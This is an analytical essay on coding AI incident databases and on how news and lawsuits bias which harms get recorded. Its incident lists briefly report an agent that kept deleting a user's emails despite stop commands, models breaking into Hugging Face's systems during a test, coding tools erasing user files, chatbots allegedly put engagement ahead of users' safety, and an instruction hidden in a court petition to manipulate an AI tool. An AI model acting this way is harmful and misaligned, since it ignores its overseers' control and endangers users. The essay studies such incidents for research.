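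A coder therefore needs to ask both whether the victim was using the system and whether the harm came from a conflict between the victim's aims and someone else's. The answers combine as follows.

| | Nobody's aims ran against the victim's | Somebody's aims ran against the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| The victim was using the system | User failure | Disputed, as with a chatbot built to hold attention |
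| The victim was not using the system | Bystander accident | Conflict among parties |

The published codings mostly cover the question about use. But the question about aims matters just as much to the argument over whether AI mainly fails its users or mainly does damage where interests conflict.

Whether the harmed person was using the model is still worth recording, because it affects which remedies help. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of what a model can do, such as how often it invents facts, mostly address harm to its users. To protect everyone else, developers also have to study how people use the model, and even that is probably not enough.

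### Sorting 148 recent incidents

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten groups by theme. Four groups consist largely of incidents in which somebody used synthetic media against somebody else: scams (27 incidents), political influence operations (25), sexual imagery (12), and other misuse of images, voices and reputations (12). These groups contain 76 incidents, or 51 per cent of the total, and at first glance all of them are conflicts among parties.

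Another 13 incidents, or 9 per cent, concern institutional decisions and economic harms such as automated moderation, layoffs and rents. The remaining 59, or 40 per cent, are in groups that do not clearly fit the division: errors in legal and other formal records (19), robots and vehicles (18), chatbots (11), and AI agents and cybersecurity (11).

Reading the titles one by one changes this first impression. Two incidents in the political group are failures toward users. Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard from a school strike in Minab, Iran, as showing an unrelated disaster, and Grok reportedly called a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Two incidents in the reputation group are hard to place because the people involved may not have meant any harm. Police in Spokane, Washington, reportedly passed off an AI-generated picture of an injured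 dog as real, and memorial posters for a school transport crash in South Africa reportedly showed invented children.

This leaves 72 clear conflicts among the 76, and the other six groups contain 19 more. In four of those 19, people allegedly consulted ChatGPT in connection with killings or attacks. In another, somebody hid an instruction in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to manipulate the AI tool Galileu. The full division by title follows.

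| Atherton's group | Incidents | Conflict | User failure | Bystander accident | More than one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Political influence | 25 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual imagery | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal records | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Chatbots | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Robots, vehicles and physical safety | 18 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Public sector and automated decisions | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
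| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy and reputation | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Economic harms | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 148 | 91 | 9 | 9 | 39 |

The largest group of uncertain cases is in the formal records. In 14 of them, someone issued a document with errors that an AI system had apparently introduced. Most are court filings, but they also include a KPMG report, a South African government white paper and a US State Department map that mislabelled every African country it named. These fit the definition of a user failure because the user relied on the system and was harmed as a result. But a client, an opponent or a reader may have been harmed more, and a coder who allows only one victim per incident could reasonably call some of them bystander accidents. There is less doubt about an Arizona appellant who faced sanctions over false citations, because the appellant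 had no lawyer and so there was no client to harm.

Seven of the robot and vehicle incidents are clearly bystander accidents. For example, a robotaxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and a Waymo reportedly got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. Passengers are users, so a Waymo failed a user when it drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and its passenger got out. Some incidents can't be classified from their titles. Floodwater swept another Waymo into a waterway in San Antonio, but it is unclear from the title whether anyone was inside.

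Wrongful arrests are also hard to classify, because people could disagree about whether they are accidents or the result of a conflict. Police in Maryland and Florida allegedly arrested Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon after facial-recognition errors. The police presumably wanted the real culprits, so the arrests look like accidents that harmed bystanders. But people who object to police use of facial recognition would say the arrests result from a conflict, because the police gain from the technology while the public bears the risk. The same disagreement would affect many older incidents. In the Cambridge data, government bodies were the deployers in 37 per cent of the cases with a known developer and a different known deployer, and a third of those involved the police.

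The agents group contains one of the clearest failures toward a user. An AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and continued despite commands to stop. A cybersecurity breach isn't always a conflict. In another incident in the group, OpenAI's models reportedly broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The victim was an outsider, but OpenAI had no apparent wish to harm it.

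### Chatbots that seek engagement

Only one of the 11 chatbot incidents is a fairly clear user failure. The AI Incident Database summarises a lawsuit over the care of Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who asked ChatGPT about worsening dizziness and pain. GPT-4o allegedly suggested less serious causes, advised Winters to stay at home and keep still, and discouraged him from going to hospital. He reportedly had large blood clots in both lungs. If the allegations are true, the system gave a user bad advice, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have gained from it.

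Three other cases in which a user came to harm are harder to classify. Character.AI's chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content and to material about self-harm. GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded the suicide of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal. The simplest choice is to count all three as failures toward users, since the victims were users.

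The argument for calling them conflicts is that the company's interests may differ from the user's. A company may earn more when people spend longer with its chatbot, and a chatbot that flatters users or never ends a conversation may hold their attention better than one that sends them to a doctor. On this view, the chatbot harmed the user by doing what its maker had rewarded it for. The opposing view is that training a chatbot to please people has side effects that nobody wanted, including the company, which faces lawsuits and bad publicity because of them.

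To decide between these views, a coder would need to know whether the company had noticed the behaviour and kept it because removing it would reduce use. The coder might learn this from internal documents, but not from a one-line title. The fairest approach is to count these cases separately and report how the totals change when they move from one category to the other.

This choice matters more for older incidents. The 76 per cent figure in *From Incidents to Insights* rests partly on social media companies, whose recommendation systems, many critics say, serve the platform at the user's expense. In one of the study's examples, an investigation by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that TikTok showed new users false or misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of their joining. It is debatable whether TikTok's system was working for those users. The 76 per cent figure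 therefore shows that users were often harmed, but not that the systems failed to do what their owners wanted.

### The range for this batch

Conflicts account for between 91 (61 per cent) and 103 (70 per cent) of the 148 incidents. The higher figure adds all six uncertain chatbot cases, the two wrongful arrests, the pictures from Spokane and South Africa, and a deadly US strike, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, on an Iranian school. It also adds a Waymo that reportedly stood still while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside.

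User failures account for 9 to 42 incidents and bystander accidents for 9 to 41, or 6 to 28 per cent in each case. The ranges overlap because many uncertain cases could go into either category. The 16 uncertain formal records affect these ranges most. If all of them are user failures, they alone add 11 percentage points to that category.

The titles support a fairly firm conclusion that conflicts outnumber user failures, by more than two to one even if every possible user failure is counted as one. The editor's search of the Kosovo press doesn't explain this, since conflicts would still make up 57 to 66 per cent of the batch without the 15 entries from that search. That range falls within the 40 to 73 per cent that Li and colleagues' causes imply for generative AI, although the two lists cover different kinds of AI.

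Most of the events in the batch are conflicts, but most of the victims counted in its titles may come from a single failure toward users. Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated a devastating earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. No conflict in the batch has a title that mentions anywhere near as many victims.

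## Checking how news coverage selects incidents

Among AIID's recent entries, conflicts outnumber user failures by more than two to one. Conflicts may happen more often, but they may also be easier to record. When the OECD launched AIM, it called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". Most incidents very likely do go unreported, but those could involve either the same mix of harms or a different one.

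To find out, a researcher would need the *recording probability* of each kind of harm, which is the chance that a given database records a harm of that kind. Nobody can calculate this from the databases alone, because that also requires the number of unrecorded harms. But a researcher can look at where cases drop out before reaching a database.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

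1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The same bias can act at several filters. If a harm happens in a small country, for example, there may be no local journalist who covers AI, and if an article does appear, a contributor to the database may not be able to read it.

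An example with invented numbers shows how the filters combine. Suppose there are 10,000 viral deepfake videos of politicians promoting investment schemes, and 10,000 private conversations in which a chatbot wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe together. Each of these users is ill for a week.

Thousands of people see each deepfake of a politician, and the politician's office soon calls it a fake. Copies stay online, and journalists write about it. A user who falls ill after following an AI system's advice about medicines may blame a virus, or may suspect the medicines but blame the pharmacist. The user may also delete the conversation, and probably tells only a few friends. If an article appears, a contributor is equally likely to notice it in either case. The editor then rejects slightly more of the advice cases, because one person's account may not establish that the advice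 caused the illness.

| Filter | Deepfakes that pass | Deepfakes left | Advice cases that pass | Advice cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Recording | 90% | 7,290 | 50% | 1,250 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 80% | 5,832 | 10% | 125 |
| Capture | 40% | 2,333 | 40% | 50 |
| Scope | 90% | 2,100 | 80% | 40 |

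Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter, so multiplying the percentages gives the right answer even if the filters influence one another. In this example, a deepfake has a 21 per cent chance of becoming an entry, compared with 0.4 per cent for a piece of bad advice. The deepfake is more than 50 times as likely to become an entry, although it is at most eight times as likely to pass any single filter. If the two harms were equally common, 98 per cent of the entries would be deepfakes.

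### Public and private harms of both kinds

The example compares a public conflict with a private user failure, and it supports the common claim that databases over-record public controversies and under-record private user failures. It doesn't include a private conflict or a public user failure, though both can occur.

Mengesha and colleagues describe three profiles of incidents but do not assign them probabilities. Incidents with a high chance of inclusion are acute, dramatic, new and unmistakably related to AI. They harm individual English-speaking consumers who have resources and complain loudly, and they happen in regulated sectors or fashionable fields. Examples include an American chatbot whose shocking reply spreads on social media until the company makes a statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

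Incidents have a moderate chance of news coverage when people can detect and record them but something hinders attribution or disclosure. Examples include algorithmic bias revealed through litigation, harms that academic surveys find before the press does, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

Incidents are unlikely to make the news when they are slow, subtle and spread over many people, who are often poor or far from the places that journalists cover. An example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to bring a claim, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

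These profiles don't match the division between user failures and conflicts. The high profile favours harm to consumers, many of whom are users. In the credit-scoring example, the lender uses the model, so the rejected applicants are third parties. Their case is a bystander accident or a conflict, depending on whether the lender gained from the bias.

A voice-cloning scam is a private conflict. The family on the phone may never learn that the voice was synthetic, in which case they can't attribute the scam to AI and it goes uncounted. They may also be too embarrassed to report it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't disclose what they do and that failed attacks go unreported. Their method compares harm with exposure, and for both cyberattacks and deepfake scams the data were too poor to determine whether the problem was getting worse.

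Some private user failures do reach AIID. The 109 entries that Atherton describes for February to April 2026 include a report that Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. A user reportedly became emotionally dependent on a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grieved whenever the chatbot lost track of earlier conversations. The two deletions were sudden, new and easy to blame on the software, as in the high profile. People who use such tools also probably know where to complain. The dependence developed slowly and in private, so it is a better counterexample.

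The common claim is still partly right if user failures are private more often than conflicts are. This seems plausible, because a chatbot conversation usually has one human witness, while a political deepfake has to reach an audience to have any effect. But the size of the gap depends on how many conflicts are public, like the deepfake, and how many are private, like the scam call.

### What the press has covered more and less

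The OECD's 2026 study of AIM tracked how coverage shifted among 14 themes, on subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined.

These themes are hard to sort into user failures and conflicts. Synthetic media and cyberattacks are mostly conflicts, but health could include a chatbot's bad medical advice and a fake video of a doctor selling a useless cream. Child safety could include a chatbot that harms the child using it and a classmate who makes fake nude pictures. A change in a theme's share therefore doesn't show which kind of harm the press is covering more.

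A theme's incident count may also fall because journalists have grown used to it. Novelty helps an incident get into a database, so a harm could become more common while each case becomes less likely to make the news. Mengesha and colleagues give sexual deepfakes made without consent as an example of a harm so widespread that counting individual incidents no longer works well, and they recommend population surveys instead. These deepfakes are conflicts among parties, so under-recording affects conflicts as well as failures toward users.

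The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes incidents as a falling share of AI news, but the OECD (2026) reported at a conference in January that the share was stable. The two statements may cover different periods. On either account, reported incidents have not grown faster than AI news as a whole.

The AIM list gives a sense of what news coverage selects. Of 18 entries dated 26 and 27 November 2026, ten were hazards, including warnings from the Pope, the head of Germany's financial regulator and JP Morgan. The other eight were about AI-driven hacking in South Korea, election deepfakes in Brazil and Spain, planned layoffs at the software company SAP, exam cheating in South Korea and Portugal, child abuse material in Australia, and an AI-generated Dostoevsky that delivers propaganda on Russian television.

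All eight involve one party in conflict with another. None of the 18 entries describes a system that had already failed the person using it. The closest is Estonia's warning about the data security of the chatbots DeepSeek and Qwen. Some chatbot very likely gave harmful advice in those two days, but a person who receives bad advice has to contact a journalist before it can become news, whereas journalists routinely hear about regulators' speeches and police charges.

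### Slow harms to children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, each once for the harm to the child and once for the harm to society. AIM supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47, so the results mostly reflect the news that AIM picks up.

Sexualisation was the most common harm to children, with 316 incidents, and sexual exploitation accounted for another 131. Together they make up a third of the collection. Many of these incidents are conflicts. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Harms that tend to affect a child who uses the system were less common, with 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, 69 of self-harm and 66 of worsening health.

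Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this ranking as a measure of what harms children most. They argue that dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report. In one of their cases, which they coded as loss of life, a 14-year-old died by suicide after several months in an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. If the boy had only become withdrawn and dependent, there would probably have been no news article about him, and so no entry in the data.

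This is a good reason to think that the databases miss many slow harms to users, but it doesn't show how many, because the collection contains nothing about unreported cases. Compulsive use is a slow harm, and it was the most common of the psychological harms, so slow harms can reach the databases in some numbers, perhaps once a lawsuit or an official investigation gives journalists an event to write about.

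Some cases of dependency may also be missing because each incident could be coded with only one harm to the child. A case of dependency that ended in death, for example, counts only as a death. The researchers coded the type of failure separately, and in 146 incidents the main failure was that the child relied too much on the system or that its design misleadingly resembled a person. Only 49 of those 146 were coded as psychological harms, so a researcher who looked for dependency only in that category would miss most of the incidents in which it may have played a part. These figures are approximate, because agreement between two coders working separately was only 0.67 on the type of failure and 0.73 on the category of harm.

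### Slow harms to workers

Some slow conflicts arise at work. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched AIM for American entries between January 2023 and August 2024 that listed workers as an affected group. The search returned 600 entries with 6,744 articles, about 11 per entry. AIM had marked 35 per cent of these entries as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all entries in the database.

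The entries were concentrated in the arts, entertainment and recreation, where 70 per cent of those about workers were future threats. Many concerned copyright or the use of a performer's likeness. Ledford points to the Hollywood strikes as an event that drew heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry was to harm from AI. Actors and screenwriters have unions, publicists and famous colleagues, so as victims they are more easily heard than a warehouse worker whose shifts become slightly less predictable every month.

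Ledford also searched AIID, which then held 721 incidents, and found 57 in which AI had affected people's work. The search for "scheduling" led to only six incidents, all about software that assigns shifts. Ledford concludes that neither database gives policymakers an adequate picture of how AI affects labour and that incident reporting may be the wrong tool for this. The study covered only what the databases contained, so it can't be used to estimate how many harms to workers are missing. It does show that recorded harms are hard to find, since AIID had no filter for workers and AIM had only one broad label.

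Two AIM entries from November 2026 suggest which job losses AIM is likely to miss. In one, SAP was considering at least 10,000 layoffs, which AIM counted as an incident. The other is a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace up to 24 million jobs worldwide within five years, though most of the losses might come from posts that employers leave unfilled. When a post is left unfilled, nobody loses a job on a particular date, and journalists have no dismissed employee to interview. If the forecast is right, AIM will record announcements of mass layoffs but miss most of the lost jobs.

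In these cases the employer's interests conflict with those of its workers or of people who wanted to work for it. The bias against slow harms therefore leaves out conflicts between parties as well as failures toward users. Correcting it would add both dependent chatbot users and people who lost shifts, skills or prospects because of systems used for someone else's benefit.

### Many reports but one incident number

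A controversy can be over-represented because it gets far more news articles than a similar harm, or because a database gives it more entries. Only the extra entries affect a breakdown that counts incidents.

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), heavy news coverage mostly adds reports to an incident rather than new incidents. AIID lists 45 reports for Incident 1375, which concerns OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police to violent ChatGPT conversations before a school shooting in British Columbia. Its *General public of Kosovo* page lists three reports for Incident 1515, in which apparently AI-generated videos showed voters arriving at an airport to support a politician. Counting reports gives the first incident 15 times the weight of the second, while counting incidents weights them equally.

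AIM's four-day window can turn a story that stays in the news for months into several entries, so the claim that databases over-record famous controversies is more convincing for AIM than for AIID.

Heavy coverage can still affect which events enter AIID, because an event needs at least one report to be included. Suppose each article has an independent one-in-ten chance, a figure invented for illustration, of reaching somebody who submits it to the database. With *n* articles, the chance that at least one is submitted is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 27 per cent for an event with three articles and 99 per cent for an event with 45. Fifteen times as much coverage makes the event less than four times as likely to enter, and beyond that point more coverage makes almost no difference.

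Searching articles for keywords can also reintroduce the effect of coverage, because an incident with more articles has more chances to contain a keyword. This probably explains why the 57 labour incidents that Ledford found by keyword search had 533 reports, or about nine each, while the average for AIID was about five. The roughly 70 incidents that matched a keyword but weren't about labour also had about nine reports each, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from journalists' interest in AI at work. A text search for user failures or conflicts will also tend to find heavily covered incidents.

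Two charts linked from the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page can help check for these effects. One shows the outlets that report incidents, and the other shows the time between an incident and its first report. The outlet chart sizes each outlet by its number of reports, so it overstates the importance of outlets that follow a few big stories. To see which outlets' coverage determines what gets recorded, a researcher could count the incidents for which each outlet supplied the only report. A researcher could also compare the share of user failures that rest on a single report with the share of conflicts that do. If the share is much higher for user failures, that would suggest that many others narrowly missed being recorded.

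### How far local searches can correct the selection

AIID's editors know about these biases and try to offset them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across by chance, but some set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to find reports in other languages. Before the search of the Kosovo press, Atherton spent part of February to April 2026 searching news sources and fact-checking services across south-eastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed.

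The search recovered incidents that English-language news had largely missed. At least ten of the 109 new entries came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. One involved a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, and several others dated from 2024, so they had gone unrecorded for more than a year. Atherton observes that scammers often use the same template everywhere but insert a doctor or presenter whom local people trust. English-speaking readers would not recognise most of these people.

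The AI Incident Database (AIID) has also expanded beyond newspapers. Of five reports on its front page in mid-November 2026, only one was a news article, from Taiwan. The others were a warning from Slovenia's medical chamber about a fake video of a surgeon, a Japanese city's notice about an autonomous bus that had hit a stone wall, a New York hospital's notice about patient data, and a research group's account of AI agents that had tried to attack its website. Nobody was hurt in the bus accident, and it might never have reached the international press that AIM relies on.

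But these searches find few of the failures that users experience in private. All ten entries from south-eastern Europe are conflicts: nine scams and one network of fake profiles that promoted a political party. This may be partly because of where Atherton looked. Fact-checking services expose false claims that circulate in public, so they report many deepfakes, but no similar service reviews what chatbots tell people in private. The official notices have a similar limitation. A medical chamber will defend a doctor whose face appears in a scam, and a city will explain why its bus has stopped running, but there is usually no institution to publish a notice for a user who received bad advice.

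In the invented example of the six filters, a better search changes only the capture rate. Doubling that rate from 40 to 80 per cent for both harms would double the number of entries but leave deepfakes at 98 per cent of the total. Doubling it only for deepfakes, as a search of fact-checking services might, would make a deepfake more than 100 times as likely to be recorded as a piece of bad advice. Local searches can therefore make the record of conflicts more complete while making the recorded proportions of conflicts and user failures less accurate.

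A search aimed at user failures would have to start elsewhere, perhaps with consumer-advice columns, patients' groups and forums where people complain about software. If an editor searched these sources for three months and still found mostly conflicts, that would be much better evidence that conflicts really are more common.

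## Checking how lawsuits and court records select incidents

Lawsuits and court records can reveal private failures toward users that incident databases would miss if they relied on news coverage alone. No institution publishes a notice when a chatbot gives someone bad advice in private, but that person may be able to sue. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is normally public and may quote conversations that no journalist has seen. Courts also record some AI errors while deciding disputes unrelated to AI.

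### What a harm needs to become a lawsuit

To sue, an injured person needs an identifiable defendant, provable damage, a legal claim that covers it, and money to pursue the case. In the United States, injury lawyers often pay the costs themselves in return for a share of any award. A lawyer who works this way will usually take a case only if the chance of winning multiplied by the lawyer's share of the likely award exceeds the cost of the work.

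As an invented example, suppose the lawyer's share is a third and any case against an AI company costs $50,000 to run. A user who was ill for a week after a chatbot gave wrong advice about medicines might have a 50 per cent chance of winning $2,000, so the case is worth about $333 to the lawyer. A family whose child died might have a 10 per cent chance of winning $3 million, so their case is worth $100,000. The lawyer will take the second case, although the first is five times as likely to succeed.

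These requirements also keep many conflicts out of court. The victim of a deepfake scam rarely knows who made the video, so they have nobody to sue. In the Cambridge study of AIID, most incidents with no identifiable developer or deployer involved deepfakes. Conflicts that reach the civil courts tend to be suits against companies. Atherton's lists of new entries include a suit over the algorithms that the landlord UDR allegedly used to set rents in San Diego, and one by the radio host David Greene, who alleges that a Google product copied his voice.

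Victims don't have to pay for a criminal prosecution, but prosecutors still need a suspect. In May 2026, AIID added two cases under the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. The authorities had named a man in both cases.

Public attention may help a plaintiff find a lawyer, but it matters less than whether the defendant can pay. An AI company is much easier to find than a scammer and has much more money. Failures toward users should therefore be more likely to lead to lawsuits than conflicts among parties, at least when the damage is severe.

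### Invented citations in court filings

One kind of failure toward users reaches the public record without anyone suing an AI company. A chatbot invents a legal precedent, the user cites it in a court filing, and the opponent or the judge can't find it. The BBC's *ChatGPT* (2023) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger's lawyers relied on ChatGPT and the airline's lawyers told the judge that several of the cited cases seemed not to exist. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 709*, a judge in Manchester found that a litigant without a lawyer had presented one invented case and false excerpts from three real ones.

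Courts catch these errors because somebody has a reason to look for them. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a warning from Linda Kevins, a New York judge, that such errors waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party. The opposing party also gains by exposing them. The judge may then describe the error in a public written decision. Few other errors that chatbots make in private are both checked by an opponent and officially recorded.

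Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. His collection had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). That is more than the whole of AIID. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, though it includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

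AIID holds few of these cases. Between February and July 2026, it added 14 entries that, judging by their titles, are about AI errors in court papers. Charlotin logged 897 cases for the first half of the year, about 64 times as many. The periods differ by a month, and some of AIID's 14 date from 2025 or earlier, but neither fact could explain much of the gap.

The two counts also moved in opposite directions. Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though decisions found later may raise the newest figures. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. AIID's additions rose from three between February and April to 11 between May and July, so a researcher with only AIID's entries would probably have concluded that the problem was getting worse.

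AIID's selection also favours prominent lawyers. Its 14 entries include errors by two famous American law firms, Sullivan & Cromwell and Boies Schiller, by an attorney at the US Department of Justice, and by the Crown Prosecution Service in England. Only one title mentions a person without a lawyer. Yet most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and found such people in 885 of 1,492 American entries, or 59 per cent. These cases are the clearest failures toward users in the collection, because the person using the chatbot had no client who might have suffered more.

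The OECD's AIM compresses these cases differently. It groups fines against several lawyers in California, New Jersey and elsewhere into a single entry, *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025).

These user failures are missing from the general databases even though courts have published them. Of the six filters, most of the loss happens at capture, or because editors see little use in another example of a familiar error. The loss is large enough to affect the balance between user failures and conflicts. Charlotin logged 435 cases for the second quarter of 2026, while AIID's May-to-July batch contains 91 clear conflicts. If 59 per cent of the 435 involved people without lawyers, about 257 were clear user failures. But adding them all to AIID's count would be unfair without an equally thorough list of conflicts, such as every deepfake scam in police files.

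Charlotin's list covers the United States best because court information is more accessible there, and it leaves out invented citations that nobody challenged. Charlotin doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered", which may be right, but the list can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain such errors because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

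### Suits over deaths and self-harm

Lawsuits against chatbot makers have put much more intimate conversations on the public record. In autumn 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, which Jiao and colleagues use as an example. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot told the boy to come home to it. Without the chat messages, an outsider would have known only that a teenager who spent a lot of time on his phone had died.

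The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the US Constitution's free speech protection covered the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report cited by Mengesha and colleagues.

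Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a suicide coach and isolated Adam from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of Adam's safety. If that is true, the complaint reveals what the company's software detected, which even the full conversation would not have shown.

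The Raines' case is still before a court in San Francisco. A judge there coordinated it with 12 similar suits in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family's suit shows that a family outside the United States can use an American court to record a case that its own country's press might never have reported.

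Of the four chatbot incidents AIID added between May and July 2026 in which the user came to harm, at least three seem to come from lawsuits. One involves the Florida pastor with blood clots. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's suit that appears to be behind the entry on Alice Carrier. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* matches the entry on the California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced.

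Thirty-three lawsuits are still very few compared with the millions of harmful conversations about self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimate. Most of those conversations presumably didn't end in a death or an injury that a court could attribute to a chatbot. The lawsuits therefore greatly improve the record of the worst outcomes but add almost nothing about the other harmful conversations.

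### Allegations and findings

A complaint gives the plaintiffs' side, and they choose which messages to quote. OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025 by saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company maintains that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. Both accounts could be accurate about particular messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say something dangerous.

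Entries about invented citations usually rest on firmer evidence than entries about accusations that no court has tested, because a judge has looked for the cited case and failed to find it. A count that treats both kinds alike mixes court findings with accusations. A researcher could at least record whether each case is pending, settled or decided, and check again later.

The aims of the people suing can also affect how a coder classifies incidents. Families have a legal reason to argue that a company sacrificed safety to keep people talking, since this makes the company look more culpable. A coder who accepts this argument will see a conflict between the company and its user, while one who accepts the company's defence may see an accident or no AI incident. The Raines made this argument in their allegation about engagement, but the allegation is not independent evidence that the case is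 a conflict.

### More than a year from event to entry

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The shooting entered the AI Incident Database (AIID) 391 days later, on 13 May 2026. According to the editor's notes in AIID's *Incident 1487* (2026), local journalists first reported in early April 2026 that lawyers planned to sue over ChatGPT's alleged role. Florida's attorney general announced an investigation on 9 April, and a victim's family filed a federal suit on 10 May, three days before the editor created the entry.

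Almost all of the delay came before the public knew of any link to ChatGPT. The shooting was national news immediately, but it was not yet an AI incident. Court records later included more than 270 exhibits with ChatGPT conversations and AI-generated photographs, according to Campus Security Today (2026). The accused man has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies responsibility. The company says it shared information about the suspect's account with the police after the attack, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

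The two cases that Law360 describes took about as long. Carrier died in July 2025 and the mother sued in June 2026. The California man attempted suicide in March 2025 and sued in July 2026. Editors will probably still be adding chatbot harms from 2026 to AIID in 2027 and 2028, so the count for the newest year is likely to be too low. Conflicts can also be added late, as the old Croatian scam videos were, but that was because no editor had searched for them yet. Chatbot harms are added late because a family has to find the messages, hire a lawyer and prepare a case before an editor can find anything.

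One legal dispute can add reports to a single incident in one database and create several entries in another. In AIID, the Florida investigations and suits mostly added reports to Incident 1487, which now has 46. AIM has at least four entries for the same Florida State University shooting. The first, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026), is dated 6 April, although its summary says that the families only planned to sue. *Florida Investigates OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in FSU Shooting* (2026) followed on 9 April, *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026) on 3 May, and *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) on 11 May. Because the shooting is a conflict among parties, the litigation raised the count of conflicts rather than the count of failures toward users.

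A suit may also prompt an editor to look for similar cases. AIID's next four entries, Incidents 1488 to 1491, all concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT before killings or attacks. Three of the incidents took place between February and May 2025, in Maine, Israel and Finland. Atherton doesn't say what prompted these additions, but it seems to have been the Florida case, since the entries are numbered consecutively.

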